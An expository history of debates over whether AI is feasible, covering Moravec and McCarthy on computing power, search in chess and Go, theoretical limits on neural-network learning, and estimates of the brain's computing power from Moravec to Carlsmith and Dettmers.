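Unlike Lighthill and McCarthy, Hans Moravec, a student of McCarthy's working on computer vision, came to think that slow machines were the main problem. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared how fast the PDP-10, a standard research computer, performed simple operations on an image with how fast he thought human vision performs them. He calculated that the PDP-10 was 1.6 million times too slow, or about 100,000 times if a program could skip some of the work. In a later version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976, revised 1978), he wrote that machines were "a hundred thousand to a million times too slow" for the things people do most naturally, such as seeing and hearing. The observation that these tasks are the hardest for machines is now known as Moravec's paradox.

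Moravec thought the shortage of computing power was distorting the whole field. Researchers spent years looking for efficient methods that might not exist, when a cruder method on a faster machine would have taught them more. He compared this with early aviation, where designers struggled until engines were powerful enough, and only then refined the wings. He wrote that many people in the early days had suspected their machines were too small, but had stopped saying so, partly out of wishful thinking and partly for fear that AI would look impractical and lose its funding.

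Moravec made the usual kind of feasibility argument but drew an optimistic conclusion. He expected that engineers could close the gap in computing power in about ten years by connecting large numbers of cheap chips.

McCarthy replied in the same month with a page of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster, but thought that existing computers, "well enough programmed", could achieve it, and perhaps human-level vision too. He allowed that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

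McCarthy's best objection used Moravec's own figures. From them he estimated that a PDP-10 would need only 160,000 seconds, or about two days, to process one large picture fully. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. Moravec had also written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known. McCarthy called this "simply false" and argued that if it were true, Moravec should be able to show one working slowly.

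McCarthy was right that in 1976 nobody had a program that could see as people do, even given two days to run. But his objection covers only running a finished program, and finding one also takes a great deal of computing. MobileNet, a small network that Google published in 2017, sorts photographs into a thousand categories using about 570 million multiply-and-add steps per picture. A PDP-10 performed at most about a million instructions a second, so with enough memory it might have sorted one picture in ten minutes. The standard training collection has about 1.2 million pictures, and running the network once on each would have taken the PDP-10 more than twenty years. Training requires dozens of these passes, each with extra work to adjust the parameters.

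Moravec was right that a shortage of computing power limited what researchers could achieve in 1976. The machines were too slow for the methods that eventually worked, and better programming would not have made up the difference. The later record supports him. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions a second until around 1990. When they reached a hundred million in the mid-1990s, robots began to do things that had been hopeless before, such as driving long distances at speed. McCarthy's claim that a 1976 computer could have been enough is still hard to refute, because nobody has a lower bound on the computing that intelligence needs.

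He was wrong about the date and the methods. The ten-year plan assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which nobody paid for, and AI needed better learning methods as well as faster machines. McCarthy's guess was vaguer. He told a reporter in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years.

### Chess by fast search

Chess programs improved for the next twenty years mainly because they searched faster and wasted less of the search. The most important way they reduced waste was alpha-beta pruning, which McCarthy had been among the first to suggest. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees it a score of 3, then starts on a second move and finds that the opponent has a reply that holds it to 1. The program can drop the second move without looking at the other replies, because that one reply already makes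 it worse than the first.

Pruning never changes the program's choice. If the program looks at the best moves first, it has to examine only about b^(d/2) positions, the square root of the bᵈ it would examine without pruning. Looking at the worst moves first saves nothing, so programmers put a lot of effort into guessing which moves to try first.

IBM's Deep Blue, which had specially designed chips, examined about 200 million chess positions a second. With 30 choices at each turn, a full search twelve moves deep (six for each side) covers about 5 × 10¹⁷ positions, which would take Deep Blue 84 years. With perfect pruning, it takes about seven seconds. Real programs fall somewhat short of perfect pruning and search much deeper along forcing lines, but pruning is roughly how a search that looked hopeless fitted into the three minutes or so a player has for a move. Deep Blue beat the world champion,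 Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match on 11 May 1997, as Hoekenga recounts in *Mind over Machine*.

Deep Blue's scoring formula contained a lot of knowledge from chess masters, but it still just added up features of a position. McCarthy had expected master-level chess to need programs that recognised patterns and worked with "chess ideas", and Dreyfus had thought that a crude scoring formula would mean crude play. Both underestimated what a crude formula can do with a deep enough search. A program that looks twelve moves ahead detects a threat to a piece because its search reaches the moves where the opponent captures it. Pruning applied to all 10¹²⁰ games would still leave 10⁶⁰ positions, but Deep Blue could beat Kasparov by examining only a tiny part of them.

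### Go by learned judgement

The same approach failed in Go. With 250 choices at each turn, a search twelve moves deep must examine about 5 × 10¹⁴ positions even with perfect pruning, which would take nearly a month at Deep Blue's speed. The program would still have no good way to tell who was ahead in the positions it reached. In *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army*, a reporter recalls that after Kasparov's defeat Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and a Go enthusiast, told him, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go".

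For a Go program that worked like Deep Blue, a century was a plausible estimate. If computers double in speed every 18 months and pruning is perfect, such a program can look one move further ahead about every six years. A hundred years would add about seventeen moves, and Go players sometimes read further ahead than that.

The first improvement came from a new way to judge positions. From 2006, programs played a position out to the end thousands of times with largely random moves, counted how often each side won, and spent more of their time on the moves that did well. Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown*, published a decade after Deep Blue's victory, reported that a new algorithm could take on strong human players. Programs were still far from beating the best professionals.

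AlphaGo, built by Google's laboratory DeepMind, added neural networks to this kind of search. One network, trained at first on about 30 million positions from games between strong players, made the search tree narrower by proposing the few moves worth considering. A second, trained on games that AlphaGo played against itself, made the tree shallower by estimating from the board alone who would win. In March 2016, 19 years after Hut's forecast, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

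AlphaZero followed in 2017 and learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, by playing against itself. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the strong conventional program it played, examined 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the rest. Chess programmers objected that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish, so DeepMind ran a 1,000-game match on fairer terms. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

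Learning still took a great deal of computing. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in training and examined about 800 positions before each move, which comes to a few trillion positions if a game has about a hundred moves. DeepMind had therefore done much of the searching in advance and stored the result in the network's parameters. A few trillion is a tiny fraction of 10¹²⁰, but it was enough because positions resemble one another, so what the network learned from one applied to others it had not seen. Searching during play still helped. An earlier self-taught version for Go played at roughly the level of a professional without looking ahead, and became far stronger than any person when it was allowed to search.

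The argument from combinatorial explosion therefore rested on a false premise, that a program must search all or much of the game tree to play well. Shannon had rejected that premise in 1950, in the same paper that estimated the tree's size. Deep Blue was consistent with Lighthill's milder claim that any judgement in a chess program must come from human experience, but AlphaZero disproved it by learning without human games.

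Dreyfus had correctly described the ability that programs lacked. The network that proposes a handful of moves does much the same job as the player who notices an undefended rook, and Go programs became strong only when they had something similar. But the network runs on digital computers, which Dreyfus had thought impossible, although he later viewed neural networks more favorably. Chess still has too many possible games, by Shannon's estimate, for anyone to try them all and learn whether White can force a win.

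## Proofs that learning needs impossible computing or data, 1969–2024

Go programs got past the combinatorial explosion by learning which moves to consider. Since 1969, though, theorists have proved limits on learning itself. Critics have taken several of these results to show that machines could not learn hard tasks with any computing power or data that people could supply. The mathematics is sound, but the critics' conclusion usually depends on a condition that real learning tasks don't meet.

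### What a single layer cannot compute

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, in the late 1950s. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. Rosenblatt's training rule shifts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. If some set of weights classifies every example correctly, the rule finds such a set after a finite number of corrections.

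Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) showed that a perceptron cannot do some tasks, whatever its weights. The smallest case is exclusive or (XOR), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and requires the answer yes only when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the perceptron has weights w₁ and w₂ and answers yes when its weighted total exceeds a threshold t. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so t is at least 0. When only one input is 1, the answer must be yes, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t. Then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are 1.

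Their main theorems cover a stronger machine that adds up the outputs of many detectors. Each detector can compute any function of up to k points in a black-and-white picture. The machine can tell whether the number of black points is odd, a task known as parity, only if at least one detector looks at every point in the picture. No fixed k is enough for it to tell whether a figure is in one piece in pictures of every size.

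A network with a layer of hidden nodes between the inputs and the output can compute XOR. One hidden node outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, another outputs 1 if both are, and the output node outputs 1 if the first does and the second doesn't. Minsky and Papert knew this. But Rosenblatt's rule requires the right answer for each node it adjusts, and the examples give right answers only for the output node. Minsky and Papert wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", meaning the extension to many layers, and called explaining or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. Many people later remembered the book as a proof that neural networks were a dead end, but on the general question of whether networks with several layers could learn, it contained only that judgment.

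In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed to it. Minsky and Papert replied in an epilogue to the 1988 edition of their book that the successes so far were tiny. One network had needed 1,208 passes through the 64 possible six-bit strings, or 77,312 trials, to learn to recognise which were symmetrical. Minsky and Papert wondered whether the training time would grow exponentially with the length of the string.

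For some functions their suspicion was right. Suppose the right answer is the parity of some secret subset of n inputs. Backpropagation improves a network by small steps that each reduce the error, but a wrong guess about the subset produces almost the same error whichever subset is correct, so the error doesn't show which way to step. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated this in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). Yet anyone who knows that the answer is a parity can find the subset from slightly more than n examples by solving linear equations. Photographs and speech are evidently easier for backpropagation to learn, because a network that has found part of a pattern already makes fewer mistakes. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used it to train a network with 60 million parameters, which won the ImageNet photograph-recognition contest by a wide margin.

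### Training a network with three nodes

Even if suitable weights exist, finding them may take too long. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that this can happen with a very small network. Their network has n inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden nodes and one output node. All three nodes work like perceptrons. The problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network give the correct answer for every example in a list.

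NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. A method is quick, or runs in polynomial time, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. 3-SAT is in NP because anyone can check a proposed setting of the variables against each condition in turn. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A quick method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

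Blum and Rivest started from set splitting, which theorists already knew to be NP-complete. The task is to divide items into two parts so that no group on a given list lies wholly within one part. For example, there might be three items and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Blum and Rivest turned each item into a training example in which only that item's input is 1 (100, 010 and 001) and required the answer no. They turned each group into an example in which all its members' inputs are 1 (110 and 011) and required yes, as they did for 000.

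In the case that matters, the two hidden nodes must together cut off every "no" example and leave every "yes". The items that the first node cuts off form one part, and the rest form the other. If a whole group fell into one part, the node that cut off each member would also cut off the group's own example, because the weights add up. That example has to be a "yes", so each group must be split. Suitable weights therefore exist exactly when a valid division exists, and here putting item 2 on its own is a valid division. Six more examples rule out the other ways the output node could combine the hidden nodes.

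J. Stephen Judd had shown a year earlier that training is NP-complete for networks in general, even if the network only has to get two-thirds of the examples right. His hard networks had irregular connections and grew with the number of inputs, which is why Blum and Rivest wanted a simple one. Abrahamsen and colleagues later proved a stronger result in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*. They showed that finding weights that bring the total error below a given level is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is probably harder than anything in NP.

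By then engineers had trained networks with 175 billion parameters. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which all concern the worst case. If the common belief about NP is right, every quick training method fails on some sets of examples. The theorems don't establish how common those sets are, and the ones in the proof are disguised set-splitting puzzles, unlike ordinary collected data such as photographs of cats. Blum and Rivest concluded that people looking for a perfect training method could not escape the difficulty just by keeping networks simple, but they left open whether a different network might learn the same examples easily.

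"Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete" also gives a case where a larger model is easier to train. If the network's output node computes the XOR of two perceptrons, training is still NP-complete when each input can take three values. But the XOR depends only on whether the product of the perceptrons' two weighted sums is positive or negative, and that product is itself a weighted sum of the original inputs and the products of pairs of inputs. A single perceptron that receives those products as extra inputs can therefore fit the same examples, and a standard method finds its weights in polynomial time. With 100 inputs, this perceptron has about 5,000 weights, compared with about 200 for the three-node network.

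In experiments with backpropagation, Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014) used one network to label random examples and then trained new networks to reproduce the labels. New networks of the same size did badly, although some setting of their weights would have reproduced every label, while larger ones succeeded. Simple algebra suggests why larger networks are easier to train. If a network has as many hidden nodes as there are training examples, its hidden weights can stay at random values and only the output node's weights need adjusting. With N examples, this means solving N linear equations in N unknowns, which is quick and almost always possible. The NP-completeness proofs concern the difficulty of fitting examples with a network that is barely big enough, which can be avoided by using a larger one.

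But a network that large can fit any training data, even if the labels are meaningless. Zhang and colleagues (2017) gave photographs random labels, and standard image networks learned them perfectly. A perfect score on the training examples doesn't show that a network will do well on new ones. Its performance on new examples depends on how many examples it was trained on and on the assumptions used to fill in the cases between them.

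### The number of examples

The best-known argument that learning needs too much data comes from Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. Imagine training the same learner many times, each time on a fresh set of examples of the same size. For a given input, let y be the correct answer, which may vary from case to case, and g the average correct answer. Let f be the learner's prediction, which depends on the examples it happened to get, and f̄ the average of f over all the training sets. Writing E for "the average of", the expected squared error is

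E[(y − f)²] = E[(y − g)²] + (f̄ − g)² + E[(f − f̄)²]

A learner's expected squared error is the sum of three terms. The first is noise, which no learner can remove. The second is the square of the bias, the difference between the learner's average prediction and the average correct answer. The third is the variance, which measures how much its predictions vary from one training set to another. Suppose the average correct answer is 10 and the noise is 1. If the learner's predictions average 12 with a variance of 3, the expected error is 1 + 2² + 3 = 8.

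A learner that ignores its data has no variance but probably a large bias. One that fits every example exactly may have almost no bias, but it copies the noise. Geman and colleagues expected a small network to have too much bias and a large one too much variance. They tested this on 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people, flipping a fifth of the pixels to make the task harder, and trained each network on 200 digits. Bias generally fell and variance generally rose as they added hidden nodes. Even the best network got roughly 40 percent of new digits wrong.

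With unlimited examples, a network that slowly grows can remove both kinds of error. For recognising objects in real scenes, however, Geman and colleagues concluded that "too many examples would be needed". Faster computers wouldn't help, because the shortage was of examples. They thought programmers would have to build in the important properties, and that working out which ones to build in was harder than learning. In one experiment, comparing digits by how far one must bend to match another led to noticeably fewer mistakes than comparing them pixel by pixel.

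Part of this advice was good. Convolutional networks, which took over image recognition after 2012, have a built-in bias. They apply the same small detectors everywhere in a picture, so a network that learns to spot an edge in one corner can spot it anywhere. But this bias is much weaker than the one Geman and colleagues thought necessary. They expected that designers would have to build in most of the ability to sort things into categories, whereas convolutional networks learned it from about 1.2 million labelled photographs.

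As the supply of examples grew, learners needed less built-in bias. Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) trained a network with much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network has. Trained on 1.3 million photographs, it did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size, but trained on 14 million to 300 million, it matched or beat them. Geman and colleagues were therefore right that a learner with fewer assumptions needs more examples, but wrong that nobody could supply enough of them.

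### Error that falls twice

They also expected variance to keep rising as networks grew. The formula is an identity, so it always holds, but it doesn't require variance to rise with the number of parameters. In *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (2019), Mikhail Belkin and colleagues measured the error on new examples as they made models larger. The error first fell and then rose, as the textbooks predicted, peaking where the model had just enough parameters to fit every training example. It then fell again, often below its earlier minimum. They called this double descent and found it in neural networks and several other kinds of model. For a network trained on 4,000 images of handwritten digits, the peak came at around 40,000 parameters, one for each of the ten outputs on each image.

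At the peak, there is roughly one way to fit all the examples, noise included, and the model's predictions may have to swing widely between them. A larger model has many ways to fit them, and training tends to find a smooth one. Suppose a model must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights do, but gradient descent starting from zero ends at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

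Geman and colleagues may have seen the start of the second fall. Their largest network had 24 hidden nodes, which gives 6,418 parameters, and it learned 200 digits with ten outputs each, or 2,000 numbers in all. Variance dropped for their largest networks, which they attributed to complications in training and to their decision to stop training early. That may be the whole explanation, since stopping early also reduces variance.

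For linear models like the one with two weights, mathematicians can prove which solution training reaches and often calculate its error on new data. For deep networks, they mostly can't. Du and colleagues (2019) proved that training drives the error on the training examples to zero if the network is wide enough, but the proof requires networks far wider than any that engineers use and doesn't explain why the solution works on new examples. Theories based on how many different functions a network could represent are little help, because the same network can memorise random labels and learn real labels well. Geman and colleagues had already found that such theories require discouragingly large numbers of examples when applied to networks. Nobody can yet calculate how much data a network will need for a new task, so engineers run small versions and measure how the error falls.

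In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow looks at what neural networks produce rather than how they learn. They produce a set of probabilities that a computer can calculate efficiently and that gives every possible output at least some minimum chance. The data often come from processes too complicated to describe in this way, but a model can still handle such data by treating the parts it can't work out as random. For example, when a text contains a random password, a language model spreads its probability over the possible characters. On the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Fortnow calls the paper a first step.

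### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

The most ambitious of these arguments covers every possible method of learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build human-like AI by learning from records of what people do. She has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The paper contains a proof that her problem is intractable, meaning that the resources it needs grow faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

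The formal problem, AI-by-Learning, has these parts. D is a source of examples, each of which pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. K is the maximum length of the program that the engineer may produce. The task is to sample from D and find a program A, no longer than K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) is a behaviour people might show in s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

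|B| is the number of possible behaviours and |B_s| is the number that people might show in s, so |B_s|/|B| is the score a program would get by guessing at random. The margin ε(n) can be as small as 1 divided by some fixed power of n, and the engineer's probability of success can be similarly small. These requirements look very weak, since the program only has to do slightly better than guessing.

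The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most a given length predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, assuming, as most theorists do, that no fast algorithm, even a randomized one, solves NP-complete problems.

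If some method solved AI-by-Learning quickly, we could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. We would give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour. We would then run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh strings and keep the best. If a perfect program exists, the method will eventually find one that beats chance. If none exists, no program beats chance, so the method can't find one. We could therefore use the test results to distinguish the two cases quickly. This contradicts Hirahara's theorem, so no quick method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

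*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) traces the flaw to a change in the meaning of D. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the record of human behaviour, but in their proof D can be any source that a computer can sample from efficiently, including one designed to be impossible to learn, such as the output of a cryptographic code. The proof shows that no single method learns quickly from every such source, which was already well known. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard sources.

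The theorem's proof would also rule out tasks that computers can already do. Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet photographs and points out that the same proof works, although neural networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. The proof also works for sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which takes a few lines of code.

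One test is whether a program can learn to predict human behaviour. McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020) trained a program called Maia on millions of chess games between amateurs, and it predicts the exact move a person will make about half the time. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so guessing would be right about 3 percent of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues restrict their conclusion to capacities that deal with an unlimited range of situations, so they could reply that it doesn't cover chess, a narrow game with fixed rules. But they count language among these capacities, and language models correctly predict the next word of texts they have never seen far more often than random guessing would.

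They also reply that their theorem describes what happens as situations become more and more complex. Systems can do well on simple situations and still be "wrong in exponentially many situations" overall. No finite test can refute a claim about endlessly growing complexity, but for the same reason, the theorem gives no basis for a forecast about the next few decades.

Van Rooij and colleagues also present the result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. Her perfect data do make the task easier, but having to cope with every possible source makes it much harder, so, as Guerzhoy argues, the result isn't a lower bound on the real task. The proof also doesn't rule out a quick method for human behaviour in particular. A program that already behaved like a person would need no data, and it would still fail on most of the other sources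 that the theorem covers.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) restates the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning methods have the same expected error when averaged evenly over every possible task. A method that does better than another on some tasks therefore does worse, on average, on the rest. That counts against the idea of a learner that can learn literally anything, but people can't do that either. Human-level AI needs to do well only on the tasks that people do well, and these have a great deal of structure in common.

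The proof could perhaps be repaired by showing that human behaviour contains something as hard to learn as a cipher. For example, people can follow any procedure with pen and paper, so a record of what they do might include the results of arbitrary calculations. Guerzhoy answers that a learner can probably pick up the procedure if the record includes the working, and that the task is unnatural if the record leaves it out. Nobody expects a learner to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret key. It is also far from obvious that people carry out arbitrary procedures rather than a limited set of known ones, most of which programmers have written as code.

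Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. Proving that human behaviour is or isn't learnable would need an exact mathematical description of how people behave, which nobody has.

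## Estimates of the brain's computing power, 1976–2020

None of those theorems gives the number of operations per second that human-level AI would need. People who estimate it usually start from the brain, because nothing else does human-level mental work. Moravec did so in 1976, when he calculated that a standard research computer was up to 1.6 million times too slow for human vision. Since then, optimists have used such estimates to argue that computers are almost fast enough, and sceptics to argue that they won't be this century.

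### Counting pulses at synapses

Neurons are the brain's main signalling cells. When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse along a fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. At each synapse, the pulse makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The commonest estimate of the brain's computing power counts these events and allows some number of arithmetic operations for imitating each one:

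operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × pulses per neuron per second × operations per pulse at a synapse

Only the number of neurons is well established, at about 86 billion. Carlsmith found that most sources give between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the whole brain.

Older estimates mostly assumed far too high a firing rate. In 1999 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all of them to do so. Peter Lennie, a neuroscientist, calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, averaged 1.8 pulses a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. At 13 a second they would use more than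 the whole body. He estimated that they actually average 0.16. Electrodes have often recorded higher rates, but they tend to pick up the busiest cells. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 pulse a second.

The last factor depends on how much of what happens at a synapse matters. In the simplest model, a pulse adds the synapse's fixed strength to a running total in the receiving neuron, which takes one FLOP. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed about 40 FLOPs, because a pulse's effect builds up and fades over some 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith used 100 as a high figure, to leave room for things neuroscientists may have missed. The total ranges from 10¹³ FLOP/s with the lowest value of every factor to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with the highest.

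A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. A simple standard model of this takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10¹⁵ for the brain, and a much more detailed one takes about a million, or 10¹⁷. Some researchers have trained neural networks to predict the output of a single real or simulated neuron, and running those networks takes 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell. If every neuron needed that much, the brain's total would be 10¹⁸ to 10²¹. This is probably the best evidence for very high estimates, but Carlsmith gives it little weight. A large network that imitates a cell well shows that this much computing power is enough, but a smaller network might do as well.

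### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec thought computation should be measured by its result, not by counting the pulses that produce it. So he looked for a part of the brain whose job a computer could already do, and in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998) he chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

The optic nerve carries signals from the retina to the rest of the brain along about a million fibres. Each fibre reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

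1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

which engineers write as 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain comes to 100,000 × 1,000 = 10⁸ MIPS, or about 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Moravec's estimate allows only about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He meant the estimate for efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at a time without simulating individual neurons.

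The weak step in Moravec's estimate is the multiplication by 100,000. In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg, a specialist in computer models of the brain, objected that the retina is unusual tissue, flat and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional web. He added that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He thought this made Moravec's figure too low, but a smaller ratio lowers the estimate to between 10¹² and 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec preferred to compare volumes, because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice as large. But he described the retina as less than a centimetre square, when it covers about 11 square centimetres. With his own thickness of half a millimetre, the brain is less than 3,000 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls to about 3 × 10¹².

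Moravec used chess to check his estimate. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) rated Deep Blue at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check was weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and later programs weakened it further. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament against strong human players while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. The fraction of his brain that Kasparov used is therefore a poor guide to how much computing chess requires.

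### How much detail to copy

According to Carlsmith, Kurzweil used both approaches in his 2005 book. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, had taken 10⁸ calculations a second, or 10,000 per neuron. Kurzweil scaled this up to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. He also estimated 10¹⁴ from a model of how people locate sounds. For a copy of one person's personality, he estimated 10¹⁹, based on 1,000 calculations per synaptic event.

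Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated how much computing power it would take to copy a particular brain in software. The estimate depends on how much detail the program tracks. For each level of detail, they multiplied the number of items by the FLOP needed to update one item and by the number of updates per second. The finest level for which they gave a figure has 10²⁵ molecules, each needing 1,000 FLOP per update and 10¹⁵ updates per second, for a total of 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

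| Estimate | What the computer does | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil (2005) | Does the same job as the brain, scaled up from models of parts of it | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Copies one person's personality | 10¹⁹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Tracks groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Tracks every neuron and connection | 10¹⁸ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Tracks the electrical state of small parts of each neuron | 10²² |
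| Sandberg and Bostrom | Tracks the cells' chemistry as well | 10²⁵ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Tracks every molecule | 10⁴³ |
| Carlsmith | Reproduces the signals between cells, and learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith | Performs the brain's tasks in any way at all | 10¹⁵ probably enough; less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is required |

Most people at the workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's study expected that a faithful copy of a brain would need a level of detail that takes between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s to simulate. Carlsmith's range is lower mainly because he was estimating how much computing power would be enough to do what the brain does, whether or not the result is a copy of anyone's brain. For that purpose, a chemical process inside a neuron matters only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells.

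The experts Carlsmith consulted disagreed about how much of the brain's detail a program can leave out. Some wanted evidence before adding anything to simple models that had worked, while others wanted it before removing anything from the full complexity of the cell. Neuroscientists can't yet settle this by experiment, partly because they don't know what task most circuits perform. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published figures from 10¹² to 10²⁸ and warns that some of them don't look credible.

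### Dettmers's 10²¹

The best-known sceptical estimate is in *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, a 2015 blog post by the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers. Kurzweil had expected computers to match the brain by about 2020 and strong AI to follow by about 2030. Dettmers replied that Kurzweil's figures relied on outdated neuroscience and that a technological singularity, meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century.

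His main evidence was about dendrites, the branching extensions of a neuron on which most of its synapses sit. Neuroscientists had known for some years that dendrites can produce electrical pulses of their own, and experiments published in 2013 had shown that these pulses matter for how neurons process information. Dettmers argued that a neuron therefore does much more than add up its inputs, and that a single one resembles a whole convolutional network. His calculation was

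86 billion × 200 × 10,000 × 5 × (5 × 50) × 5 ≈ 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

| Factor | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| 86 billion | Neurons in the brain |
| 200 | Calculations per neuron per second |
| 10,000 | Synapses on each neuron |
| 5 | Recent moments that still matter at each synapse |
| 5 × 50 | Branches on each neuron: 5 on each of 50 dendrites |
| 5 | Recent moments that still matter at each branch |

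Dettmers's estimate uses the number five twice because charged particles linger in a neuron for a while, so recent activity still affects it. People take about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video, and he chose five from that range. He called the total a lower bound because he had left out the chemistry inside the cell, the switching of genes and about a dozen other processes.

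Steven Byrnes, a physicist who had recently begun to study the brain, replied in *Comments on “The Singularity is Nowhere Near”* (2021). He liked the post and was willing to accept the first three factors, at least roughly, but he objected to multiplying them by the rest.

The formula pairs every synapse with every branch of the same neuron, which makes 10,000 × 250 = 2.5 million pairs, although each synapse sits on only one branch. Byrnes couldn't see why a computer would need a separate calculation for a synapse and a distant branch. A program could add up the inputs on each branch and then combine the branches. That takes about 10,000 + 250 = 10,250 operations, roughly 240 times fewer.

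The two factors of five are also larger than necessary. Together they require 25 calculations, one for each pairing of a recent moment at the synapse with a recent moment at the branch. Byrnes proposes storing a few numbers that describe the neuron's present state and updating them at each step, instead of recalculating that state from past moments. This would remove most of the factor of 25. Most synapses have received no pulse in the past few hundred milliseconds, so skipping them would cut the computation by another factor of about ten.

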